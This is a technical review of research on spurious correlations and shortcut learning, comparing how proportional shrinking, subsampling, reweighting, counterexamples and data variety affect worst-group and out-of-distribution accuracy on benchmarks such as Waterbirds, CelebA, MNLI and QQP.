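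All these error rates are far smaller than the 40% error rate of an ordinary network on the worst group of Waterbirds. The theory assumes that a linear boundary can separate every training example, and for normally distributed data this requires the distance between the classes to grow with the size of the dataset. The theory is better at explaining why trimming reduces the error than why the error was so large to begin with.

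### Tests on Waterbirds and CelebA

Chaudhuri and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on all the training images, then trained a new final layer on either the full dataset or a subset with groups of equal size. Because their theory applies best in low dimensions, they repeated the comparison after compressing the network's 2,048 features into four, which kept about 99% of the variance.

| Dataset | Features | Worst group: all images → equal groups | Average: all images → equal groups |
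|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2,048 | 63% → 88% | 89% → 93% |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 66% → 89% | 88% → 94% |
| CelebA | 2,048 | 36% → 83% | 95% → 91% |
| CelebA | 4 | 40% → 83% | 95% → 90% |

Trimming clearly helped the worst group, and the gain was about as large with four features as with 2,048. The distributions of the main features also had visible tails, unlike a uniform distribution. These results fit the theory, but they do not establish that outliers caused the improvement. The experiments do not show that four features could separate the training images perfectly, as the theory assumes. If they could not, ordinary training would favour the majority simply because it contributes more to the average loss. No one altered the tails to see whether the benefit of trimming would disappear. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim only that the mechanism might contribute to subsampling's success.

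The experiments also provide little evidence about training on a small dataset from the start, because the trimmed data affected only the final layer. The network had already learned its features from every image.

### When every example affects the boundary

Outliers matter less when the number of features is far larger than the number of examples. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) studies normally distributed data in this setting, where effectively every training example lies on the margin. It finds that noise from the many majority-class examples outweighs the part of the classifier that should recognise the minority class.

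For a max-margin classifier with no adjustable constant term, the minority error is approximately

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{n_{min}}}{\sqrt{1 + n_{maj}/n_{min}}}\right),$$

where $s$ is the strength of the signal and $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds $x$. Proportional shrinking leaves the fraction $n_{maj}/n_{min}$ alone but lowers $n_{min}$, so the error rises. Cutting only the majority lowers the fraction, so the error falls.

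The training objective can also demand wider margins for minority examples, a remedy that Nagarajan and colleagues proposed for geometric skew. With the best choice of margins and equal signal strengths, the error becomes

$$Q\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{1/n_{min} + 1/n_{maj}}}\right).$$

This never improves when either class loses examples. For $s = 0.3$, the two formulas give these minority errors.

| Majority examples | Minority examples | Ordinary margins | Tuned margins |
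|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 38% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 46% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Subsampling helps a lot under ordinary training, but keeping all the data and tuning the margins works better. The deleted examples contained useful information that ordinary training had used badly.

The formulas closely matched simulations with 100,000 features. When Mor and Carmon fine-tuned the pretrained image model CLIP, the results only partly agreed with their theory about which adjustments work best. Their analysis is about classes of unequal size, so although they point out several parallels with spurious correlations, the formulas do not directly describe cases like cows on sand.

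### Accidental correlations

A training set also contains correlations that are absent from the process that produced it. Statisticians often use "spurious correlation" for exactly these. Suppose each photograph has $d$ irrelevant features, each as random as a coin toss. A single feature's correlation with the label is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, but the largest of the $d$ correlations is roughly

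$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln d}{n}}.$$

For 1,000 features, the largest chance correlation between a feature and the label is about 0.37 with 100 photographs, 0.12 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 10,000. If the labels are balanced, a correlation of 0.37 means that feature agrees with the label in about 69% of the photographs, compared with 52% when there are 10,000 photographs.

*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the largest accidental correlation, including for the best combination of several features. This correlation also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when the number of features is fixed. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) notes that, at a fixed sample size, the largest correlation can approach 1 as irrelevant features are added. The chance that at least one of 1,000 coin-toss features matches every label is 62% with ten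 photographs and 0.1% with twenty.

More data removes chance patterns because accidental matches and mismatches even out. The link between cows and grass is not due to chance, so it remains, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of it. At *p* = 0.9, the correlation between background and label is 0.8 in the underlying process. The correlation in a random sample of 100 photographs will typically be within 0.06 of that value, and in a sample of 10,000, within 0.006.

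Learning an accidental pattern is overfitting, so unlike learning the other kind, it lowers ID accuracy as well as OOD accuracy. A smaller dataset can therefore reduce OOD accuracy without increasing the drop from ID to OOD accuracy.

Weak but real cues fall between these cases. Suppose many independent background details each agree with the label 60% of the time. Nagarajan and colleagues show that enough such cues, added together, can classify every training example correctly. A standard probability bound guarantees this with 95% confidence for about 380 cues and 100 examples, or about 610 cues and 10,000 examples. A smaller dataset is therefore easier to fit perfectly without the core feature. Unlike accidental patterns, these cues still help on new data from the same source and fail only when the background changes.

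Shrinking a dataset at random can also remove the counterexamples by chance. If we kept a random one in fifty of the Waterbirds training images, an average of 1.1 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land would remain, but about 32% of the time there would be none. Random shrinking preserves the skew only on average, and the rarest group is the most likely to disappear.

### Predictions for the two kinds of shrinking

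| Effect | Proportional shrinking | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Norm growth | Stronger, weaker or unchanged skew, depending on how the norm grows | No preferred direction for the spurious weight, so zero on average |
| Outliers, normal data | More minority errors | Fewer minority errors |
| Outliers, bounded data | Slightly more errors | No gain |
| Noise in high dimensions | More minority errors | Fewer with ordinary margins, but never fewer with tuned ones |
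| Accidental correlations | More of them | More of them |

Subsampling the thousand photographs to 200 removes the link between animal and background, but if there are 1,000 irrelevant features, it also raises the largest accidental correlation from about 0.12 to 0.26. Subsampling is worthwhile when the built-in correlation is strong and enough minority examples remain to learn the core feature.

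When all groups shrink by the same proportion, the most useful measurement is accuracy in each group. Outliers and high-dimensional noise should mainly lower accuracy in the minority group, which widens the gap between the groups. Accidental correlations should lower accuracy in both groups. A fall in OOD accuracy alone would not distinguish between these explanations.

The accounts of norm growth, outliers and high-dimensional noise all assume a linear classifier, training data that it can separate perfectly, and training long enough to reach the max-margin solution. They also take the features as given. A deep network has to learn its features from the same examples, and with a smaller dataset it may learn the shape of a cow poorly while still recognising grass easily. That would increase its reliance on the background even if none of the geometry changed.

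## What do experiments that change the number or variety of examples find?

The linear theories reach different conclusions about proportional shrinking because they are based on different assumptions about the data. A clean test would change only the number of examples, keep the skew and the number of training steps fixed, and report majority and minority accuracy separately. Such experiments are hard to find, especially on reasoning tasks. Most of the useful evidence comes from experiments that came close to this design, or that instead changed the number of counterexamples or the variety of the data.

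### How a size experiment can mislead

As in the linear theory, a smaller dataset can look more harmful simply because training was shorter. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022) describes an experiment in which Tu, Lalwani and colleagues trained a model on MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, and also tested it on HANS, where two sentences share their words but may not share their meaning. For example, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors". With more training steps on the same data, accuracy on HANS kept rising after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off.

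ID accuracy may also fall, in which case the OOD drop is misleading. In the invented example below, *p* is 0.9 and the OOD test set reverses the correlation, so OOD accuracy equals minority accuracy.

| Training set | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 98 | 60 | 94.2 | 60 | 34.2 |
| Small, model A | 80 | 50 | 77.0 | 50 | 27.0 |
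| Small, model B | 98 | 50 | 93.2 | 50 | 43.2 |

With the smaller training sets, OOD accuracy is 10 points lower for both models, but the drop from in-distribution to OOD accuracy shrinks by 7 points for model A and grows by 9 for model B. Model A got worse on both kinds of data, while model B got worse almost only where the shortcut misleads it. Judging by the drop alone would wrongly suggest that shrinking the data made model A more robust.

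A random subset also usually contains fewer distinct cases, so any change may come from lost variety rather than the smaller number of examples.

### Experiments that come close to proportional shrinking

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, planted a cue of known strength in MNLI, which has three labels. They added a number code to 30% of the training examples. The code gave the correct label for 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of these examples, depending on the version of the dataset, and a wrong label for the rest. They trained BERT on each version and tested it repeatedly as it trained. Early in training, accuracy approached 100% on examples with correct codes and fell almost to 0% on examples with wrong ones. The effect was stronger when the codes were correct more often.

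The skew stayed fixed while BERT saw more examples, but within one training run, the number of steps rises with the number of examples seen. The result could therefore mean that small datasets encourage shortcuts, or equally that BERT learns the code first, whatever the size of the dataset.

In another comparison by Utama and colleagues, two models processed similar totals of examples, counting repeats, but different numbers of distinct ones. A model that went once through 5,000 examples was unsure of its answers, giving most of its chosen labels a probability of around 0.4, where an even split would be 0.33. A model that went three times through 2,000 examples, for a total of 6,000, was much more confident. Having fewer distinct examples therefore seems to have made the model more confident, but greater confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater reliance on the code.

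They also trained BERT on random sets of 2,000 ordinary MNLI examples. These models scored 79–85% on test examples that a simple classifier could solve from word overlap, and 56–59% on the rest. The gap suggests that the models relied heavily on overlap, although the remaining examples may also be harder for other reasons. We can't tell how much the small dataset contributed without the same comparison for a model trained on all 392,000 pairs.

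Among experiments on natural text, a baseline in Joshi and He (2021), *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, comes closest to shrinking a dataset proportionally. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT but with more pretraining, on random samples of about 1,000 to 5,000 examples from SNLI. Random sampling keeps the dataset's cues at about the same strength. Accuracy on MNLI, the OOD test, rose with the number of examples. This is reasonable evidence that shrinking a dataset lowers OOD accuracy, but not that it increases reliance on a shortcut, because MNLI shares some of SNLI's cues, such as the link between negation and contradiction. A model can therefore use those cues and still do well on the test.

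For reasoning tasks, the evidence is even less direct. *Improving LLMs' Generalized Reasoning Abilities by Graph Problems* (2025) continued the pretraining of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, on between 20% and 100% of a collection of graph problems. With 20% of the data, the model did about as well as the original on mathematics, logic, common sense and code. With more data, it gradually did better than the original. The experiment tested whether training on graph problems helps with other subjects, and did not break any known spurious pattern in those problems.

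Researchers can also vary the number of examples without training, because a language model can learn a task from labelled examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In an experiment reported by He, the prompts contained a planted cue, such as a punctuation mark, that matched the label perfectly. GPT-3 was then more accurate on new sentences where the cue agreed with the correct label than on those where it disagreed. This gap was smaller with 32 examples than with 8. The number of training steps cannot explain the difference, so this is a hint that having fewer examples can increase reliance on a cue. But GPT-3 is an old model, and learning from a prompt may work quite differently from training.

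Together, these experiments suggest that smaller datasets usually lower OOD accuracy, but it remains unsettled whether they also widen the gap between majority and minority cases.

### A few hundred counterexamples

The evidence is clearer when researchers change only the number of minority cases, the examples that break a spurious pattern. In MNLI, a sentence that reuses another's words usually follows from it, but according to He, 727 training pairs break this pattern. QQP, a collection of about 362,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, has 247 pairs in which the questions use the same words but ask different things. One such pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?".

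Tu and colleagues trained BERT on QQP together with several related datasets. The model scored 91.3% on QQP and 45.9% on PAWS, a test with many pairs like the one about dogs. The researchers then removed either counterexamples or random examples from the training data.

| Removed from training | Change on QQP | Change on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples from QQP | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Counterexamples from QQP | 0.0 | −7.7 |
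| Random examples from MNLI | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Counterexamples from MNLI | 0.0 | −1.6 |

Removing the counterexamples from QQP hurt performance almost five times as much as removing random examples, but the harm did not appear on the ordinary QQP test. Models trained only on MNLI also needed its counterexamples to do well on HANS. A few hundred examples can therefore affect performance far out of proportion to their share of the dataset.

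Adding counterexamples without enlarging the dataset leads to a similar conclusion. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) replaced words in film and book reviews to reverse their sentiment, then trained classifiers on a mix of original and edited reviews. The table shows results for the version in which people checked which words determine the sentiment.

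| Reviews | Training data | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB-L) | Original only | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Films (IMDB-L) | Mixed | 68.9 | 80.3 |
| Books (Kindle) | Original only | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| Books (Kindle) | Mixed | 81.2 | 62.6 |

The gain on edited reviews cannot come from having more data. However, these classifiers did much worse on ordinary reviews. Using the whole mixed set instead of a size-matched subset changed accuracy by at most 4 points, so having fewer original reviews explains little of that loss.

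*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found the same trade-off in models that answer questions about images. The experiment replaced ordinary questions in a fixed-size fine-tuning set with ones where a spurious correlation tends to mislead models. As the share of misleading questions rose, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better on kinds of spurious correlation that they had not been trained on, but worse on ordinary questions. The experiment added whole types of correlation at a time, so the number and variety of misleading questions increased together.

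### Three examples can plant a pattern

A few examples can also create a spurious correlation. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed pattern to a few images from a single class in datasets of 50,000 or 60,000 training images. The patterns included small shapes in a corner and faint noise across the whole image. To see whether a network had learned to associate the pattern with the class, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 0.1.

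With the strongest noise pattern, this happened much more often after training on three altered images than after training on none. The result held in all six combinations of three datasets and two target classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. Adding the noise to test images lowered accuracy somewhat even in networks trained without it, so the learned link does not explain all of the loss. Accuracy on these noisy images started to fall further at around 10 to 100 altered training images.

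The same thing can happen with natural backgrounds. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled with both an object and a context, such as autumn or water. They removed every training photograph with a particular context, then put back a few that all showed the same kind of object. In a training set of about 39,000 photographs, putting back ten significantly increased mistaken predictions of that object in five of nine trials.

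They explain the sudden effect with a linear regression model. Let $\gamma$ be the share of one class that carries the pattern, and let $S$ be the pattern's squared strength divided by the variance of the background noise in the same part of the input. When $\gamma$ is small, solving the model shows that adding the pattern to an input changes the output by approximately

$$r\,\frac{\gamma S}{2 + \gamma S},$$

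where $r$ is the share of the label's variance that the core features leave unexplained. If $S$ is 10,000, a pattern in just 0.1% of the class already has 83% of its maximum effect. If $S$ is 10, it has 0.5%. A distinctive pattern therefore needs very few examples, because hardly anything else in the data affects the same weight.

Although the pattern was rare, it was strongly correlated with one class. It never occurred with another class, so the skew was 1 among the images that contained it. These experiments therefore don't contradict the finding that a few counterexamples can help a lot. They suggest that a large dataset gives little protection from a distinctive pattern if none of its examples contradict it. The roughly 250 questions about inventors in Tülu 3's training data were a similar case, since nearly all the other examples were unrelated to that format.

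Yang and colleagues varied the number of altered images but not the size of the dataset, so their results cannot show whether three altered images would do more harm in a dataset of 600 than in one of 60,000.

### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples needed

The size of a language model's pretraining dataset may change how the model uses its fine-tuning data. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words and compared them with the standard RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

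They then fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels could be predicted equally well from a grammatical feature or a superficial one. In one of the 20 tasks, every sentence labeled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" (the grammatical feature) and contained the word "the" (the superficial one), while sentences labeled 0 had neither. The test sentences had only one of the two features, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned. In some runs, a small share of the training sentences supported only the grammatical rule.

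| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples per 10,000 needed for the grammatical rule to start winning |
|---|---|
| 1 million | No full switch, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | Often none, but results were mixed |

Most of the models could already recognise the grammatical features when no superficial feature competed with them. Even the smaller models usually could, but they did not tend to rely on the grammatical features when a superficial one was also available. This matters for proportional shrinking because the same ten counterexamples could be enough for one model and useless for another.

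Preferences also varied by feature. Most of the models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but strongly preferred a rule based on capital letters to a grammatical one. The effect of pretraining size is mixed with the effects of model size and variety of text, because Warstadt and colleagues considered smaller networks for the smaller pretraining sets, and the standard RoBERTa had also learned from news and other web text.

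A comparison that He reports shows that network size can matter as much. After training on MNLI, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS. A larger BERT and a RoBERTa model the same size as the original BERT, but with more pretraining, both scored 74.1%. Larger size and more pretraining were not enough for the paraphrase task, where BERT and RoBERTa models of both sizes scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS. All these models are tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about recent ones from the exact thresholds, but the distinction between whether a model can detect a feature and whether it relies on that feature still applies.

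### More edited examples, but not more kinds of edit

One way to get more counterexamples is to pay people to change a few words in each example so that its label changes. The number of these examples can grow much faster than their variety. A small example from He's talk shows why this matters:

| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The book is good | Positive |
| The book is not good | Negative |
| The movie is boring | Negative |
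| The movie is fascinating | Positive |

The second and fourth sentences are edits of the first and third. After the edits, "book" and "movie" appear once with each label, so a simple word-counting classifier correctly learns to ignore these spurious cues. But the edits also leave "good" appearing once with each label, so the classifier ignores it too, although it is a core feature.

Joshi and He prove that editing only some of the core features can make a classifier worse than no editing. In their linear model, where the spurious and core signals are equally strong, the edits increase out-of-distribution error if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal, measured by squared strength.

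They found the same problem in real sentence pairs. They trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time, either all ordinary SNLI examples or 700 examples plus one edited version of each. The columns show accuracy on four kinds of edited test examples.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 69.3 |
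| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 66.8 |

Training only on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4 points but lowered it on negation by 14. When Joshi and He added more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose, so the number of examples could not have caused the improvement.

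Adding more edited examples helped less. As the training set grew from about 1,000 to 5,000 examples, MNLI accuracy soon levelled off for models trained on edited data but kept rising for models trained on ordinary SNLI. Edited data was better only below about 2,000 examples. On a separate yes-or-no question task, more edited data lowered OOD performance. Joshi and He attribute these results to the limited variety of the edits. The experiment with 1,400 examples is consistent with that explanation, but others are possible.

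The edits also strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction, which shows that adding counterexamples to one pattern can strengthen another. Among examples with a negation word in the second sentence, 52% of the ordinary ones and 66% of the edited ones were contradictions. Models trained on the edited data scored 55.7% on MNLI examples where negation did not mean contradiction, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

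### Variety can defeat a shortcut that always works

Variety can matter even when the data contain no counterexamples. The clearest case is the copying task in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*. The task's general solution is an induction head, a circuit that finds the earlier trigger token and copies the token after it.

Every training sequence has $\ell$ filler tokens, the trigger, the answer, another $\ell$ filler tokens, and the trigger again. The answer is at position $\ell + 2$ of $2\ell + 3$ (position 5 of 9 when $\ell = 3$), so it is always the middle token. A network can therefore get every training example right by copying the middle token. The OOD test uses different numbers of filler tokens in the two places, so this rule fails there but an induction head still works.

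The halfway rule still holds for every sequence when $\ell$ takes several values. But this transformer has to learn the rule as a separate link for each length, such as "from position 9, look at position 5" or "from position 11, look at position 6". Sequences of one length strengthen only the link for that length. The induction head uses the same link at every length, so every sequence strengthens it.

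The paper measures this difference with the max-sum ratio. If $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with a given $\ell$, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

The top of the fraction represents the strongest positional link and the bottom represents the induction head. The division by $\ell$ is there because attention starts out spread evenly over the sequence, so each position in a long sequence provides a weaker signal. Some examples are:

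| Training sequences | $R$ |
|---|---|
| $\ell$ is always 3 | 1.00 |
| $\ell$ from 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| $\ell$ from 10 to 15, equally often | 0.20 |
| $\ell$ from 3 to 15, equally often | 0.18 |
| $\ell$ from 3 to 8, with shares proportional to $\ell$ | 0.17 |

The paper proves that the network learns the induction head if $R$ is low enough and fails on some OOD sequences if $R$ is too high. Both thresholds are proportional to $1/N_{trg}$, where $N_{trg}$ is the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers make the task harder because each trigger receives only part of the support for the induction head. The theorem gives no exact constants, so the table shows which datasets are more favourable but not which will succeed.

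More data cannot replace variety here. But in the finite-data version of the theorem, one of the sufficient sample sizes grows in proportion to the number of equally common lengths, and longer sequences take more computation. For a given number of triggers, the training set that meets the condition with the least computation uses lengths from 1 to $N_{trg}$, with shares proportional to the length.

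In the main experiments, every one-layer network was trained on 8,192 examples, and only the range of $\ell$ varied, always between 3 and 15. As the upper limit increased, OOD accuracy tended to rise and networks copied from the halfway position less often. Networks needed a wider range when there were more triggers. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but less sharply.

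This is strong evidence that variety has its own effect, because the number of examples stayed the same and the shortcut always worked in training. The main limits are in the theory, which covers only a single layer, one large training step for each of two sets of weights, and an input that already identifies the previous token. A transformer that could learn "go halfway" as a single rule for all lengths might benefit less from variety.

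### When the extra cases are too hard

More variety is not always better. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to decide which points in a 20-point network are connected by a path. On new random networks, the transformers were almost always right about every pair of points. On networks made of two separate ten-point chains, they almost never got the whole network right. They had learned the shortcut of treating two points as connected if both have many links.

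To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. Each layer multiplies three copies of what the network has already worked out. If each copy covers paths of up to $r$ links, the product covers paths of up to $3r$. A network with $L$ layers can therefore handle distances of up to

$$3^L,$$

which is 9 for two layers. They prove that no setting with non-negative weights can do better on every network. A chain of ten points has a longest distance of exactly 9, so the two-layer transformer could have solved the test.

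Training strengthened the shortcut because many training networks contained points more than nine links apart. The transformer could not confirm such connections by following paths, but the shortcut often gave the right answer. In networks with shorter distances, following paths works and the shortcut causes errors by connecting points that have no path between them, so training on these networks discourages the shortcut. The correct feature in Colored MNIST also could not account for all the labels, but that was because of the labels themselves rather than a limit in the model.

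Ye and colleagues then trained the same two-layer transformer only on networks whose longest distance was at most 9. It generalised to the two chains, and the restriction also helped with tightly linked groups of points. Adding layers to the original transformer had not solved the problem. Including a small share of networks with longer distances in the training data did no harm.

Removing too many cases caused a different failure. A one-layer transformer can handle distances of up to 3. When the networks in its training data had distances of at most 2, it succeeded on chains of two points but failed on chains of three. When they had distances of up to 4, it struggled with both. The best limit was 3, so how much variety helps depends on what the model can handle.

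Models that write out their steps can sometimes go further beyond their training data. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a transformer learned to follow chains by reinforcement learning. Every training example needed at most four steps, but the transformer solved all the test examples, including those that needed up to eleven.

The range of lengths can still matter for such models. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained models to apply a series of operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. Models trained only on single operations had some success with series but got worse as the series grew longer. Models trained on short series did well on longer ones. Their accuracy on tests with nine operations stayed high even when one operation was missing from every training series,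 as long as it appeared on its own. Models that did not write out their steps did badly. The paper attributes this failure to spurious correlations, but low accuracy alone does not show that a model used one.

### Separating number, variety and counterexamples

The strongest evidence is for an effect of the number of minority cases. Removing a few hundred of them from QQP lowered out-of-distribution accuracy much more than removing random examples, and as few as 10 to 100 minority cases in 10,000 examples could reverse a pretrained model's preference. The copying task and the experiment with 1,400 edited examples show that variety also has its own effect. The evidence that the total number of examples matters when everything else is fixed is much weaker, and comes mainly from the GPT-3 prompts and the difference in BERT's confidence.

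Proportional shrinking reduces the total number of examples, the number of majority examples and the number of counterexamples. A random 1% of MNLI would contain about seven of its 727 counterexamples to word overlap, and a random 1% of QQP would contain two or three of its 247. The sets of 2,000 examples on which Utama and colleagues trained BERT would have contained fewer than four counterexamples on average. If a small dataset increases reliance on a shortcut, the small number of counterexamples is therefore a more likely reason than the smaller total. This is uncertain because the number of majority examples also falls, which may weaken the shortcut.

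Adding variety does not always help, since BERT trained on a mixture of RP and LP logic puzzles still failed on puzzles from a slightly altered source. These puzzles would suit a direct test of dataset size, because a program can generate any number of them with the same surface patterns. An experimenter could train on 5,600, 56,000 and 560,000 puzzles for the same number of steps, then repeat the smaller runs with extra counterexamples. If the counterexamples restored the lost OOD accuracy, the total number of puzzles would not have been the main problem.

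## Does throwing away majority examples reduce the failure?

Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest, then trains the model as usual. A variant of this method balanced the logic puzzles. In Waterbirds, the smallest group is the 56 images of waterbirds on land, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves only 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Reweighting aims for the same balance without deleting anything. It divides the loss on each example by $q_g$, the share of the training set that the example's group makes up:

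$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\ell_i}{q_{g(i)}}.$$

The groups then contribute equally to the total. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

In their 2020 study of model size, Sagawa and colleagues found that reweighting fails in large models. It had looked like the better choice because it uses all the data, and earlier work on classes of unequal size had usually found it at least as effective as throwing away majority examples.

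### Reweighting in small and large models

They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed pretrained network, turned the output into between 1 and 10,000 random features, and trained a linear classifier on those. The table shows the percentage test error in the worst group.

| Training | CelebA, smallest network | CelebA, large networks | Waterbirds, 90 features | Waterbirds, large models |
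|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 25.6 | Over 60 | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Ordinary | Over 50 | Over 50 | About 44 | About 44 |

With reweighting, average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. The smallest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of the training images in its worst group. The large networks classified every training image correctly but misclassified most new images of blond men. They had memorised the few blond men in the training set, fitting each image through details that don't recur in others.

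To help locate the cause, Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training points, each with 100 core measurements and 100 much less noisy spurious ones. At *p* = 0.9, the best worst-group error was 28.5%, from a small model, while the error of large models levelled off at about 55%. When the spurious measurements were replaced with pure noise, larger models no longer did worse. At *p* = 0.5, large models beat all the small ones. Larger models therefore did worse only when a strong skew was combined with an informative spurious feature.

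### Counting the examples to memorise

A large enough model can memorise any example, but each one it memorises increases the norm of its weights. Training favours a small norm, so the model tends to learn the rule that leaves the fewest examples to memorise.

In the simulation, the average of a point's core measurements has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise about 476 of the 3,000 points. The average of the spurious measurements almost never has the wrong sign, so a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the 300 minority points. The same calculation gives the following counts for other training sets.

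| Training set | Majority | Minority | Exceptions to core rule | Exceptions to shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,700 | 300 | 476 | 300 |
| Same size, *p* = 0.5 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 476 | 1,500 |
| Subsampled | 300 | 300 | 95 | 300 |
| Shrunk proportionally | 270 | 30 | 48 | 30 |

Subsampling reduces the norm needed to fit the data with the core rule, because it deletes majority points that a model using that rule would have had to memorise. Proportional shrinking divides the majority and minority counts by ten, and the shortcut still needs a smaller norm than the core rule. This corresponds to the case in which the norm grows like $\sqrt{n}$ and dataset size has no effect on the geometric skew.

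The count is only a rough guide, because a classifier must get each point right by a margin and can mix the two rules. Sagawa and colleagues prove a more careful version for a linear model with many noise features. They show that the squared norm of the best shortcut solution grows at most in proportion to the number of minority examples, while the squared norm of any solution using only the core feature grows at least in proportion to the size of the whole training set. When *p* is at least 0.9995 and the noise levels are suitable, a very large model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a model with no noise features, which cannot memorise, can stay below a quarter.

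Reweighting doesn't change these counts. Giving an example 62 times the weight makes it no harder to memorise, and once a model fits every example, all the losses are close to zero whatever their weights. In the linear case, training converges to the same max-margin classifier with or without the weights. But a small model cannot memorise the minority, so relying on the shortcut produces large weighted errors, and the core rule gives a lower weighted loss. The extreme-value explanation of Chaudhuri and colleagues is consistent with this, since deleting majority examples removes outliers and reweighting does not.

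On CelebA, subsampling kept 3.4% of the training images. A large network trained on them had about the same average error as the small reweighted network trained on everything (11.1% versus 11.3%) and a lower worst-group error (15.1% versus 25.6%). After subsampling, larger models also did better than smaller ones on both measures. However, ordinary training on all the images had brought the average error down to 4.6%, so subsampling improved the worst group but raised the average error by more than six points.

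### The reply about model size

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing model size does not worsen performance on the rarest groups under ordinary training (ERM). They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, with and without pretraining. As pretrained models grew, worst-group error fell on Waterbirds and the sentence-pair dataset MultiNLI, and hardly changed on CelebA. A pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error on Waterbirds than one with 18 layers. For models trained from scratch, size did not affect worst-group error.

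These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that larger models did no worse under ordinary training. Small models already performed poorly on the worst group, so their accuracy there had little room to fall as they grew. Reweighting made small models perform much better on that group, but the advantage disappeared as model size increased. Pham and colleagues call their findings complementary and limit their advice to cases where the group labels are unknown.

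The two studies also enlarged different parts of the model. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues kept the pretrained network fixed and added random features on top, which gives the classifier more capacity to memorise but no new information about the birds. Pham and colleagues mostly enlarged the pretrained network itself, which may have improved its core features. When they copied the fixed-network design, worst-group error on Waterbirds stayed around 50% for large models.

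The number of parameters also matters less than whether the model fits every training example. Sagawa and colleagues greatly improved large reweighted models by penalising large weights so strongly that the models could no longer fit all the data, although this raised average error. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that larger pretrained models generally did better in the worst group, but only with a suitable class-balancing method.

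### Subsampling against tuned reweighting

If strong regularisation can make reweighting work, a fair comparison has to tune both methods. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method on each dataset and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. CivilComments, the fourth dataset below, contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions groups such as Muslims or women. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent. The last column shows how many points the average fell when the researchers allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping.

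| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Loss with weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 9.4 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 12.0 |
| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 10.3 |

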